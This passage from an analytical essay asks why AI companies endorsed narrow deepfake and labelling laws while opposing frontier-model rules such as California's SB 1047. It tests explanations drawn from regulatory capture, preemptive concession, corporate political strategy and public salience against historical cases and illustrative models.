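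Tran and colleagues come closer to testing one form of capture through expertise, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material. They analysed 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal requests for views on AI policy, using language models to extract the sources each comment cited. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of equal length, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. So there is little sign that companies dominate through the evidence in their written comments alone. They may not need to if officials already accept their framing of the problem, and the comments don't show what happens in private meetings.

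### A prediction about who controls the rules

Regulatory capture theory predicts that companies will favour laws, whether narrow or not, that leave the standards, evidence and enforcement to the companies themselves or to officials who rely on them. They could welcome a frontier-model rule that relied on safety plans written by developers, particularly if companies had drafted the rule themselves, but would be unlikely to welcome a narrow law with a hostile enforcer.

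| Law | Who sets the standard | Who supplies the evidence | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 3211 (final text) | The legislature, in broad terms | AI providers, which test their own methods | A state technology department |
| SB 1047 (final text) | Developers, in safety protocols, subject to a ban on releases with unreasonable risk | Developers and an outside auditor | The state Attorney General |
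| TAKE IT DOWN Act (removal duty) | Congress, with a 48-hour deadline | The person depicted | The Federal Trade Commission |
| NO FAKES Act | Congress | The person imitated | That person or another rights holder, in court |

AB 3211 fits the prediction well. OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe, which supported the bill, all belonged to the industry coalition behind C2PA, a widely used technical standard for provenance data. A law requiring such data would probably have made their standard more important. After the amendments, providers would also have tested their own compliance without an independent auditor.

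SB 1047 only partly fits capture theory. Companies may have opposed the bill because the outside auditor and the Attorney General were not obviously friendly to them. But developers would have written their own safety protocols, and the amendments had reduced the Attorney General's power. Anthropic's position softened after that change, as the theory predicts, though OpenAI opposed even the weaker text.

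### Whether the theory can be refuted

Much of the public argument about AI uses "capture" to explain anything a company does. On this account, a company that supports a law has captured it, one that opposes the law is trying to prevent or weaken it, and one that stays silent is working behind the scenes or leaving the job to a trade association. A theory that fits all three positions cannot explain why a company chose one of them. Wei and colleagues note that companies accuse one another of seeking capture when it suits them.

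A company's position on a policy should not be treated as evidence of capture, because Carpenter and Moss's standard concerns what happened to the policy and why. An accusation of capture can fail because the text moved against the industry's requests, because it moved towards them for reasons unrelated to lobbying, or because the public gained from the change. Researchers can also predict which provisions a company should care about. If control matters to the company, its support should change when a bill moves enforcement from an agency to private plaintiffs, even if the cost of complying stays the same.

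This makes the theory testable, but the test requires drafts, private correspondence and meeting records, which are scarce for the AI bills. It also requires an agreed account of the public interest, but the experts in the 17 interviews named 14 goals for regulating general-purpose AI, some of which conflict.

The prediction about control takes less information to test, and the two federal bills count against it. Google and Meta endorsed the TAKE IT DOWN Act although Congress fixed the deadline and a federal agency enforces it. They may have expected the agency to be lenient, but the objection applies to that explanation unless there is evidence for it. The NO FAKES Act is harder to reconcile with the prediction, because OpenAI and YouTube endorsed it even though it leaves enforcement to people the companies cannot influence. A defender of the theory could point to YouTube's existing system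 for copyright complaints, but that is an argument about low compliance costs, and it would hold even if no company had influenced the bill's text.

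## Conceding a narrow law to avoid a broader one

A company may also endorse a law that it neither shaped nor wanted, because it expects something worse if it resists. On this account, the company accepts the deepfake laws and the labelling bill in the hope of weakening the campaign for frontier rules. That only makes sense if passing the modest law reduces the pressure for the strict one. Political scientists and economists have good evidence that businesses make concessions under pressure, but it is much more doubtful that a deepfake law can relieve the pressure for a frontier rule.

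### Employers and the Social Security Act

The US Social Security Act of 1935 created national old-age insurance funded by a payroll tax and pushed the states into providing unemployment insurance. Several prominent business leaders supported it. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, argue that most employers opposed the act, and that many of the few who backed it did so because they feared the alternatives. Their account disputes the conclusion of some scholars that business largely designed the American welfare state.

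They begin by warning how little one can learn from a vote. Every possible policy can be placed on a line from the one employers like best to the one reformers like best. If Congress is choosing between two policies near the reformers' end, employers will back the milder one, and it may pass. Anyone who looked only at that vote would think the employers had won, but they had lost earlier, as the policies they preferred dropped off the agenda.

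Before the Depression, employers rarely had to compromise this much. The states made most social policy, and state politicians worried that firms made to pay for it would leave or lose business to competitors in other states. No state passed old-age, health or unemployment insurance before 1929. The Depression shifted social policy to the federal government, so firms could no longer escape it by moving to another state. It also gave the Democrats huge majorities in Congress and strengthened popular campaigns such as the Townsend movement, which demanded old-age pensions.

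Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak, who advised the government on the bill, estimated that only about 5 percent of employers favoured anything like it. He still criticised the US Chamber of Commerce for fighting it, because he thought legislation was "inevitable". In October 1934 Robert Lund, chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers, privately told a group of employers that nearly everyone on a business council advising the government thought the council should oppose unemployment insurance. But "their disposition is to support something which they themselves don't believe in", he said, and he asked his listeners not to repeat it. Lund himself wanted to fight. His remarks are better evidence of what employers wanted than any endorsement, because companies write endorsements for legislators to read.

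The employers who cooperated gained little. Those on the government's advisory council wanted workers to contribute to unemployment insurance, but failed to secure this. More than 100 employers reportedly backed an amendment to exempt firms with their own pension schemes. The Senate adopted it, then gave way to President Roosevelt and the House. Southern employers did better, because southern Democrats held powerful committee posts and could weaken federal control over the programmes.

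Peter Swenson, another political scientist, reads the same history differently. He argues that reformers designed the act around what large employers would later come to support, partly because the payroll tax would burden competitors that had no pension schemes. This is close to the theory of raising rivals' costs. Hacker and Pierson reply that he has little direct evidence of such planning. Edwin Witte, the act's chief architect, thought unemployment insurance could probably pass "whether a single employer is for it or not". Outside the railways, private pension schemes probably covered no more than 5 percent of the civilian workforce, so few employers could have gained in the way Swenson describes. (Scholars have since had a similar dispute over Medicare.)

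Employers' behaviour after 1935 also bears on their motives. In a *Fortune* survey in 1939, only 17.3 percent of executives wanted to repeal Social Security, but only 24.3 percent wanted to keep it as it was. After the war the Chamber of Commerce proposed extending benefits to all elderly people. Hacker and Pierson interpret this plan as an attempt to contain the programme. They note that the Chamber waited to push it until the political climate looked more favourable, which suggests to them that its earlier acquiescence was partly strategic. They accept that other employers came to like the programme once they had built their own pensions around it. Strategic support can therefore become sincere, so a company's present attitude is a poor guide to why it first endorsed a law.

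In *Business and Welfare State Development*, Paster (2013) studied Germany over time, with shorter comparisons to Sweden and the United States. He found that political constraints explained changes in employers' support for social reforms better than sectoral interests did. When revolutionaries threaten capitalism itself, employers seek "pacification" and may promote social programmes. When reformers look likely to succeed but no revolution threatens, employers seek "containment" and try to limit the reform. AI companies are in the second situation at most, so the theory predicts that they will make concessions only when a strict law has a real chance of passing.

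### A model of self-restraint

The historical cases show that businesses concede under pressure, but they don't say how large a concession has to be, or when it is worth making. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, answered those questions with a model of pollution control, which Maxwell and colleagues published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000. It has three stages:

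1. Firms decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The cut has to be binding, for example because the firms have built it into their factories. If they could easily reverse it, it would not affect anyone's later decisions.
2. Members of the public see what the firms have done and decide whether to enter politics. This has a fixed cost, because people must find out how pollution affects them, learn which remedies might work and agree on what to ask for. If they enter, both sides spend money on lobbying, and that spending determines how much more the law makes firms cut.
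3. The firms compete in the market. Each chooses how much to produce, with costs that depend on the total cut in pollution.

The firms in the model are identical, so none can gain by burdening another. That rules out raising rivals' costs as a motive and leaves only heading off regulation.

The public can work out what it would win in a political fight, and the firms can work out what they would lose. A voluntary cut gives people part of what they would be fighting for, so the larger the cut, the less they gain by fighting rather than staying out of politics. Because fighting also takes time and money, people will settle for a smaller cut than the one they would have won, and the firms profit from the difference.

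How much firms gain from a concession depends on what it costs the public to organise. If organising costs very little, people save little by staying out of politics, and they will stay out only if the firms volunteer nearly everything a law would require. The firms may then do better to offer nothing and lobby against the law. If organising is very expensive, the public stays out whatever the firms do, so a concession gains them nothing. Firms therefore make voluntary cuts only when the cost of organising is between these extremes, and the cuts shrink as that cost rises. However, if lobbying itself costs the public enough, a concession can benefit the firms even when organising is free.

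Each firm would also prefer its competitors to make the concession, since all of them benefit if regulation never comes. Unless they coordinate, perhaps through a trade association, they can therefore prevent regulation only over a smaller range of organising costs.

Maxwell and colleagues show that even when a voluntary concession succeeds in preventing regulation, the public can end up better off than if firms had volunteered nothing and it had fought for regulation. This result holds only if one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, reach a less encouraging conclusion using a model that includes boycotts. When a regulator is active, firms in their model restrain themselves to forestall regulation, and the possibility of private bargaining benefits the firms and harms the activists.

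### Toxic releases in American states, 1987 to 1992

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of their theory with data on toxic chemical releases. From 1987, US manufacturers had to report their releases of several hundred chemicals, and the Environmental Protection Agency published the first year's figures in June 1989. The test covered 17 chemicals whose release was otherwise unregulated, and total releases of those 17 fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992.

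If fear of regulation caused the fall, releases should have been lower in states where the threat was greater. The economists measured the threat by each state's per-capita membership in two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Members care about pollution and are already organised, which makes political action easier. The economists compared membership with the quantity of chemicals released per dollar of goods shipped by the seven industries that produced most of the pollution. Because environmentalists may prefer to live in clean states, the economists first estimated membership from other state characteristics, such as education and voting, and then related that estimate to pollution.

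States with more members had lower release rates, by about 5 percent of the average for each extra member per thousand residents. Release rates also converged over the period in every state except Montana, where they did not fall. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that Montanans still found it too hard to organise, in a state that the Anaconda Copper company had once dominated politically.

This fits the model, but firms could have had other reasons to cut releases. Members of environmental groups are also customers and neighbours, and a firm may not want them to see it as a polluter even if no law is coming. Investors reacted too, as earlier research had found a $4.1 million fall in the stock value of reporting firms on the day the first figures came out. More importantly here, the test measures only whether a threat makes firms concede, while preemptive accommodation also requires that their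 concessions lead someone to give up on regulation.

### From voluntary restraint to endorsed laws

Maxwell and colleagues modelled firms that restrain themselves, so we extend their reasoning when we apply it to a company that endorses a law. The two acts differ in important ways. A law is in some respects a better concession, because it is binding and also covers competitors, so no firm can leave the sacrifice to others.

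But a company cannot pass a law itself, and if legislators would have passed it anyway, the company's endorsement concedes nothing, so it should win the company nothing in return. AB 3211 had already passed the Assembly easily when OpenAI's support became public, and it then failed in the Senate, so it is hard to say what OpenAI conceded.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strict law is worth 60 to its supporters and would cost the firm 100. The law has a 50% chance of passing if the supporters organise and no chance if they don't. Organising costs them K. Without a concession, organising brings them 30 on average, so they do it if K is below 30. The firm's expected loss is then 50.

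Now suppose the firm concedes a modest law worth v to the same supporters. They keep it if their campaign fails, and the strict law replaces it if they win, so winning gains them only 60 − v. They stop if 0.5(60 − v) is at most K, so v must be at least 60 − 2K. If the firm loses 1 for each unit it concedes, conceding this minimum loses it less than the expected 50 only when K is more than 5. If K is 30 or more, the supporters would not have organised anyway, so the firm gains by conceding only when K is between 5 and 30.

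| Cost of organising (K) | Smallest concession that works | Firm's expected loss with no concession | Firm's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 50 | Fight the strict law |
| 10 | 40 | 50 | Concede, and save 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 50 | Concede, and save 30 |
| 35 | None needed | 0 | Do nothing |

A concession also needs to come before supporters have paid to organise. After that, they can't get the money back, so the expense no longer gives them a reason to stop. The firm would then have to concede the full 60, which is more than its expected loss. By late August 2024, the supporters of SB 1047 had done most of their organising, and the bill was close to its final votes. An endorsement of AB 3211 that week came too late to discourage them, though it might have been meant to influence later bills.

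The companies' voluntary safety policies are closer to what Maxwell and colleagues described. They address the same dangers as frontier rules, so they offer something to the people who want such rules. But a company can rewrite its own policy, and Maxwell and colleagues' model requires a commitment that the company cannot easily reverse.

### Two constituencies

The example works only if the concession is worth something to the people who want the strict law. That was reasonable to assume in 1935, when old people who wanted generous pensions got modest ones from the Social Security Act and could at least regard them as part of what they had asked for.

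Deepfakes and catastrophic risks concern different groups of people. A woman whose former partner has posted fake nude images of her wants the images removed and him punished. The TAKE IT DOWN Act helps her, but it does nothing to reassure people who fear that a future model will help terrorists make a virus and who want developers to test their models before releasing them. If those people are the ones campaigning for frontier rules, they have as much reason to organise after the act as before.

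Maxwell and colleagues modeled consumers as a single group. They thought that adding more groups would complicate the model without changing much, because each group would side either with the firms or with the environmentalists. This is sensible when people disagree about how strict one rule should be, but it doesn't help when they want different rules.

The strategy can fail when supporters of the strict law value a concession at less than it costs the firm. Suppose they value it at only a fraction s of that cost. The firm must then concede (60 − 2K)/s, where K is the cost of organising. This is less than the expected loss of 50 only if s is above 0.4 when K is 20, or above 0.8 when K is 10. If s is zero, no concession of this kind works.

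A deepfake law would probably satisfy campaigners for frontier rules only slightly, because only some of them worry about both problems. A company that wanted to satisfy these campaigners would do better to concede a mild frontier rule than a strict deepfake law. Preemptive accommodation may therefore be a better explanation for some companies' later support for parts of frontier regulation than for the 2024 endorsements of narrow laws.

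### How a narrow law could still help

A defender of the theory can answer that a concession does not have to satisfy the campaigners, because it could reduce their chance of success by swaying legislators or the wider public. In the example, suppose a narrow law that the campaigners think worthless cuts the strict law's chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.3. Organising now brings them 18 on average instead of 30. If organising costs them 20, they give up. If it costs 10, they carry on, but the firm's expected loss still falls from 50 to 30, so the firm would gain from any narrow law that cost it less than 20.

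A narrow law could help prevent a broader one in at least three ways. One is by taking up legislators' time, since a committee that spends a session on deepfakes may not get to frontier models. That did not happen in California in 2024, when the legislature sent the governor about two dozen AI bills, including SB 1047, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*. Time may be scarcer in Congress, where a company might also hope to attach federal preemption of state laws to a narrow bill.

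Politicians may also use narrow laws to claim that they have acted. The clearest example is the announcement of the SB 1047 veto, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). It said that Newsom had signed 17 AI bills in 30 days, called them "the most comprehensive legislative package in the nation", and listed deepfakes first among the problems they addressed. More than half of the bills it described concerned AI-made or altered images, voices and video. One of them, SB 942, required AI developers to label synthetic content, as AB 3211 would have done. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, complained that Newsom publicised the bills he signed but hardly mentioned the stronger technology bills he vetoed.

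The narrow laws made the veto easier to defend, but that doesn't show that they caused it. Newsom's stated objection was that SB 1047 applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks, and he could have said the same without any deepfake bills. When he announced the veto, he also promised people who feared catastrophe an expert group on guardrails for frontier models and more state work on threats to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. He seems to have assumed that these people would want a concession of their own, beyond the deepfake laws.

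In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a frontier rule from the senator who had written SB 1047, along with eight other AI bills, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others*. If companies had hoped that deepfake laws would keep frontier rules out of California, they gained about a year at most, and that delay may have been due entirely to Newsom's doubts about SB 1047.

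The third possibility is that a narrow law could reassure voters who are uneasy about AI but have no firm view on what to do. They may not distinguish a law on fake images from a law on dangerous models, and could conclude from the first that the government is dealing with the problem. Losing these voters could seriously harm the campaign for frontier rules, which needs them more than it needs people who already agree with it.

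Research on a related question gives some reason for doubt. Critics of the debate about AI catastrophe often say that it distracts people from present harms, implying that the two concerns compete for attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds this claim largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown. A survey article, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), cites Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people exposed to stories about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe without becoming less worried about current harms. If people can hold both worries at once, easing one may not ease the other. But hearing a story is different from learning that a law has passed, and experiments on concessions address this more directly. The survey also notes that the finding does not show what happens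 inside institutions, where legislators set agendas and decide which experts to hear.

A narrow law could even increase the threat of broader regulation. Maxwell and colleagues argue that the law requiring firms to report toxic releases made it easier for environmental groups to organise, because it gave them information they would otherwise have had to gather themselves. AB 3211's test reports to a state department could have helped critics of AI companies in a similar way. A narrow law could also set a precedent. Hacker and Pierson describe how early twentieth-century business groups tolerated mild state laws on women's working hours but fought national legislation, because they feared it would lead to federal intervention elsewhere. An AI company with the same fear would oppose a federal deepfake law even if complying with it cost almost nothing.

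## Proactive and reactive political strategy

A concession meant to head off a stricter law has to come before campaigners have organised. Management researchers have studied timing more broadly, asking why some firms help to write a law while others wait for it to pass. Most of their work classifies what firms do, so it cannot explain why OpenAI opposed one California bill and supported another in the same week. Political scientists offer a more useful prediction, based on how closely voters are following an issue.

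### Waiting for a law or shaping it

US federal regulation grew sharply in the 1970s, and Weidenbaum (1980), in *Public Policy*, argued that companies needed to take a larger part in making it. He distinguished three ways of dealing with government. In passive reaction, a company waits for a law and then works out how to comply. In positive anticipation, it forecasts the law and adjusts its plans early, but doesn't try to change the law. In public-policy shaping, it tries to influence what the law requires.

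These labels describe how a company handles a single issue better than they describe the company as a whole. OpenAI was attaching provenance metadata to its images before AB 3211 came to a vote, which looks like anticipation. In 2023, before SB 1047 existed, it tried to shape policy by telling the US government that the science of evaluating AI risks was still young. Yet its support for AB 3211 became public only after the Assembly had passed the bill.

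Hillman and Hitt (1999), in *Corporate Political Strategy Formulation*, looked more closely at firms that try to influence policy. They described three decisions, which a firm makes in order:

1. Whether to engage issue by issue (a "transactional" approach) or to keep up relationships with officials between issues (a "relational" one).
2. Whether to act alone or with others, for instance through a trade association.
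3. Whether to rely on information such as testimony and technical advice, on financial incentives such as donations, or on constituency building, which means getting voters, employees or customers to press legislators.

OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 was individual and informational, while the California Chamber of Commerce's was collective and informational. Those descriptions would be just as accurate if both letters had supported the bill. Hillman and Hitt also identified features of firms and political institutions that affect each decision. Researchers can therefore test their account of how a firm lobbies, but it doesn't predict which side the firm will take.

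Firms also combine these methods. *Integrated Political Strategy* (de Figueiredo, 2009) describes how the delivery company UPS fought federal workplace ergonomics rules for ten years. UPS became one of the largest corporate donors to federal candidates, spent millions on lobbying and went to court. Congress halted the rules in 2001. The campaign was proactive in that UPS started early, but also reactive because it was resisting someone else's proposal.

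Brown (2016), in *How do firms compete in the non-market?*, points out that lobbying can be either proactive or reactive. It is proactive when a firm uses it to start an issue, and reactive when the firm uses it to fight a rule that officials have already proposed. A permanent government affairs office makes a company better at both.

Researchers can test the distinction by dating a firm's actions and measuring the pressure on it beforehand. *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments* did this for 183 US electric utilities from 1999 to 2010. Regulators review the prices a utility may charge, and consumer advocates, industrial customers and environmental groups can argue against the company at the hearings. About seven such groups took part on average. When the number at a firm's previous review was one standard deviation higher, or about 14, the firm gave 27 percent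 more to state politicians' campaigns. The effect was larger when regulators were inexperienced or close to reappointment.

This is good evidence that firms react to opposition. But the utilities responded by seeking allies among politicians, and nothing in the result suggests they gave way to their critics. An AI company under attack could likewise increase its donations without endorsing any law.

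### Oliver's five responses

In 1991 the management scholar Christine Oliver proposed a scheme that covers giving way as well as fighting. Gutiérrez-Rincón (2014), in *Beyond the internal dynamics of organizational responses to conflicting institutional demands*, sets out its five responses to outside pressure, and AI policy offers an illustration of each:

- To acquiesce is to do what the outside group asks. A platform acquiesces when it removes reported images by the TAKE IT DOWN Act's deadline.
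- To compromise is to conform in part, by balancing demands, pacifying critics or bargaining. Anthropic bargained when it offered conditional support for SB 1047.
- To avoid is to escape the need to conform. A developer would be avoiding a frontier rule if it kept a training run just below the size threshold.
- To defy is to reject a demand openly, as OpenAI did in its letter to Senator Wiener.
- To manipulate is to try to change the demand itself. Cédric O did this when he lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped Mistral.

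Anthropic's letter could also count as manipulation, because in it the company asked the state to rewrite part of the bill. Two careful researchers could therefore categorize the letter differently.

Oliver linked ten conditions to the responses. The table below combines her separate columns for defiance and manipulation because their ratings are identical.

| Condition | Acquiesce | Compromise | Avoid | Defy or manipulate |
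|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy gained by conforming | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Efficiency gained by conforming | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Conflict between different groups' demands | Low | High | High | High |
| Dependence on the groups making demands | High | High | Moderate | Low |
| Consistency with the organisation's goals | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Limits on the organisation's discretion | Low | Moderate | High | High |
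| Legal coercion | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Voluntary spread of the practice | High | High | Moderate | Low |
| Uncertainty about the future | High | High | High | Low |
| Ties between organisations in the field | High | High | Moderate | Low |

Most of the reasoning is intuitive. A firm cannot satisfy everyone when groups want incompatible things, and it takes a risk when it resists people it depends on. *Strategic Behavior in Institutional Environments* (2022), a blog post that explains the scheme, disputes two of the conditions. Oliver expected firms to adopt a practice that had spread voluntarily, but a firm that ignores a voluntary practice faces less punishment than one that breaks a law. She also expected uncertainty to make firms copy others, but it might push them to try something new instead.

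Several of Oliver's conditions fit the pattern of endorsements. A deepfake law brings a company legitimacy and hardly limits what it can build. SB 1047 could have stopped a developer from releasing its main product, and developers faced conflicting demands, since some officials wanted state rules and others wanted federal ones. But few industries face a less predictable future than AI, so the uncertainty condition wrongly predicts that OpenAI would not defy the bill. The scheme has no rule for weighing conditions that conflict, so anyone who already knows what a company did can emphasise whichever ones fit.

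Because the ratings are identical, the ten conditions also cannot predict whether a company will denounce a frontier bill or help redraft it, a difference that matters a great deal in AI policy.

Gutiérrez-Rincón also discusses a later model by Pache and Santos, who argued that demands about an organisation's goals are harder to negotiate than demands about its procedures, and that the organisation's response depends on whether people inside it support the demands. This suggests that AI developers will bargain more readily over incident reports than over a ban on releasing a model, and that companies with influential safety researchers will resist less. Both predictions can be tested, at least where outsiders can observe who has influence inside a company.

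Oliver's ten conditions don't include media exposure, which Gutiérrez-Rincón argues can strengthen or erode a firm's legitimacy and so change its response. According to *Institutionalization of evidence-informed practices in healthcare settings*, organisations openly reject a demand when they feel confident of keeping their legitimacy and outside support. A company can't be very confident of keeping either if it fights a law against fake nude images.

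### Quiet politics

Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) made public attention central to the theory of business influence. Most of the book is about corporate control, including takeover rules, a subject that matters greatly to managers but that few voters think about. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, which Culpepper attributes to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to them, much more than to campaign donations.

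De Figueiredo's review gives some support on donations. Many older studies found that contributions changed legislators' votes, but firms often donate to legislators who already agree with them. When Ansolabehere and colleagues accounted for this in 2003, the effect was no longer statistically significant. De Figueiredo reports that most scholars now think donations buy access to legislators, which firms then use to supply information.

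As in Peltzman's model, politicians defer less to business once voters start paying attention. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes Culpepper's summary that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares. Culpepper's argument is especially useful for studying change over time, since a dull subject can become prominent within weeks while the industry, its products and its compliance costs stay the same.

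### The price of a letter

Culpepper's claim is about how much influence business has. Explaining a company's public position also requires asking what the company gains and loses by sending a letter to legislators.

In an invented example, v is the public's attention to a bill, from 0 to 1, and L is what the law would cost the company. When nobody is watching, a letter from the company supporting or opposing the bill changes its chance of passing by 10 percentage points. This effect falls linearly to zero at v = 1. Opposing the bill saves the company 0.1(1 − v)L on average, but the company loses 8v in reputation if the law is popular. Endorsing the bill gains the company 4v in goodwill but raises the law's expected cost by 0.1(1 − v)L. If the company stays silent, it neither gains nor loses anything.

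| Illustrative law | Attention (v) | Gain from opposing | Gain from endorsing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake law, L = 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | Oppose, barely |
| Deepfake law, L = 10 | 0.8 | −6.2 | 3.0 | Endorse |
| Frontier rule, L = 100 | 0.1 | 8.2 | −8.6 | Oppose |
| Frontier rule, L = 100 | 0.6 | −0.8 | −1.6 | Stay silent |
| Frontier rule, L = 100 | 0.8 | −4.4 | 1.2 | Endorse |

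The company never wants either law, and no stricter law is waiting behind them. It endorses the deepfake law because opposition would be expensive and probably useless, and it opposes the frontier rule because few people would notice. As attention to the frontier rule grows, the company first goes quiet, at a v of about 0.56, and then endorses it above about 0.71. (The silent stage exists because the example makes the penalty for opposing a popular law larger than the reward for backing it.)

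The prediction holds only if most voters are on the same side. If half the public thinks a frontier rule would protect them and half thinks it would hand the industry to China, a company that opposes the rule pleases about as many people as it offends, however prominent the issue becomes.

Of the 2024 and 2025 bills compared, the TAKE IT DOWN Act fits the theory best. The harm it addressed is easy to understand, and voters could have blamed the platforms run by Google and Meta, which both endorsed it. Voters were less likely to blame OpenAI and Anthropic, which may explain why neither has a recorded position. The NO FAKES Act also fits reasonably well. AB 3211 does not fit, because provenance data is a technical subject. OpenAI and Microsoft probably had another reason to endorse that bill, such as their existing work on the provenance standard.

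SB 1047 also fits the theory poorly. By late August 2024 the bill was receiving national news coverage and Elon Musk had endorsed it, but OpenAI and Google still opposed it. Most voters may have ignored the coverage, or the companies may have expected the law to cost them more than the embarrassment of opposing it. A fair test would measure public attention before looking at the companies' letters, for example by polling voters on what they had heard about the bill.

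### Tests of the visibility claim

Researchers have tested the link between attention and influence mainly in the European Union, on subjects other than AI. *Influence, affluence and media salience* draws on 183 expert surveys with lobbyists on 41 policy issues. A group counted as influential if it considered itself influential and at least one other stakeholder agreed. LSE's *How wealthy lobby groups benefit from a silent media* (2020) explains that the analysis controlled for factors including each group's policy position, media access and type of interest. Greater economic resources still brought more influence on issues the media ignored.

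This supports Culpepper, but the survey measured reputation for influence, which may differ from actual effects on a law. It also compared rich groups with poor ones, and some rich groups are not businesses.

The Loop's *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting* reports that citizen groups had an advantage over business in putting subjects on the European Commission's agenda only when they attracted media attention. It also reports that business groups lost influence when their own lobbying became public.

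*Keeping the status quo*, a case study by Gross, examines a failed attempt to introduce a form of class action across the EU. Earlier research had suggested that European business groups usually fail to defend the status quo, especially on consumer protection, but this time they succeeded. Gross attributes this partly to low media coverage. A single case can show that this explanation is plausible, but it can't separate the effect of coverage from the effects of everything else about the proposal.

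Nariunaite found no such pattern in a student thesis on two EU climate proposals, one prominent and one obscure. Public attention, financial resources and whether a group represented industry or the environment explained little about which groups got what they wanted. The thesis compared only four industry associations and four environmental groups on each proposal, too few to be strong evidence against the larger study.

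The claim that business has less influence when the public is watching has fair support. The idea that companies therefore endorse popular laws is an inference, because these researchers measured influence and success, not public positions. A company that expects to lose may instead keep quiet or fight by less visible means, as the utilities did when they increased their donations.

### When frontier risk becomes front-page news

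If public attention explains the pattern, companies should stop opposing frontier rules in their own names once voters begin to worry about advanced AI. Companies with well-known consumer products should move first, since they risk offending the most customers. The shift should follow the news within weeks or months, even if compliance costs don't fall.

AI companies' support for safety laws would probably be shallow, because a newspaper can report that a company backs a law far more easily than it can explain an amendment to the definition of a covered model. A company can therefore endorse a bill's purpose and keep bargaining over its size threshold, liability rules or effect on state law, which get less public attention. If its private requests stay the same after it changes its public position, public attention explains the new position better than a change of mind does.

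Companies may also shift their opposition to trade associations. *Conflict and salience as drivers of corporate lobbying?* argues that corporations are more likely to lobby alone when an issue is contentious and the public cares little about it. OpenAI's solo letter on SB 1047 is consistent with that if voters were not paying attention. By the same reasoning, a company that dislikes a popular frontier rule would let an association oppose it. Fewer critical letters from individual companies would therefore not prove that the industry had accepted regulation.

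Companies can also try to reduce public attention to an issue. FAOS (2021), a labour-market research centre at the University of Copenhagen, summarises a set of articles that extend Culpepper's work. The articles found that salience is socially constructed rather than inherent in a subject, and that businesses use various strategies to keep politics quiet. An AI company might, for instance, propose that a technical committee settle the difficult questions, which would move them out of the news and into meetings where the company's expertise counts for more. Commenting on the same research, *Quiet politics in tumultuous times* concludes that quiet politics "seems alive and well" despite a decade of noisier, populist politics.

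If a company's support for a law depends on public attention, that support should weaken as attention fades, even if the risks have not changed. The company might then return to opposing similar bills or ask legislators to delay a law it had praised. Public concern rose suddenly after the AI incidents of 2026, which made it possible to watch for the first half of this cycle in how companies responded.

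## The case that companies mean what they say

A simpler explanation than the strategic ones above is that companies believe what they tell legislators. Deepfake laws punish a familiar harm that one person does to another. SB 1047 would have required developers to prevent disasters that had never happened and that other people might cause, using tests that nobody had agreed on. Someone with no financial interest in AI could easily favour the first kind of law and oppose the second.

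Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, drew roughly this distinction. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* quotes her as saying that bills on synthetic pornography and AI-made election advertisements had "a firmer evidentiary basis". She had some interest in the outcome, though. Lovely (2024) reported in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that Lofgren had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology companies and venture capital, and that her daughter worked on Google's legal team.

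OpenAI's letter supporting AB 3211 was consistent with its letter on SB 1047, in which OpenAI said the federal government should regulate frontier models but accepted targeted state laws on problems such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. However, Jason Kwon wrote both letters and may have had both bills in mind.

### The reasons the companies gave

OpenAI objected mainly to who would regulate. It argued that federal agencies had the expertise to handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that states would dilute this expertise by competing for the same few specialists. Senator Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to having the Attorney General and a state board enforce the bill, but it did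 not dispute the safety plans or the tests.

In a June 2024 letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta vice president Rob Sherman wrote that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the testing California's AI bill required. According to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), he also argued that the bill would discourage developers from publishing their models by making them liable for events they were not equipped to prevent. Google's complaint was more economic. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes the company's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI.

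Industry groups made the most direct argument that the state should regulate uses rather than models. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM launched, asked legislators in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* to shift their focus from model development to risky applications. The California Chamber of Commerce told the California Assembly that liability should rest with the user who intended harm.

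### Regulating uses instead of models

A model that can explain how viruses spread may help a nurse, a novelist or a terrorist. The danger depends on the user's intentions and resources, such as access to a laboratory, and the developer usually knows neither. Similarly, a bank that screens loan applicants with a model is better placed than the developer to check whether the model treats them fairly. For harms like these, it makes sense to put the duty on whoever uses the model.

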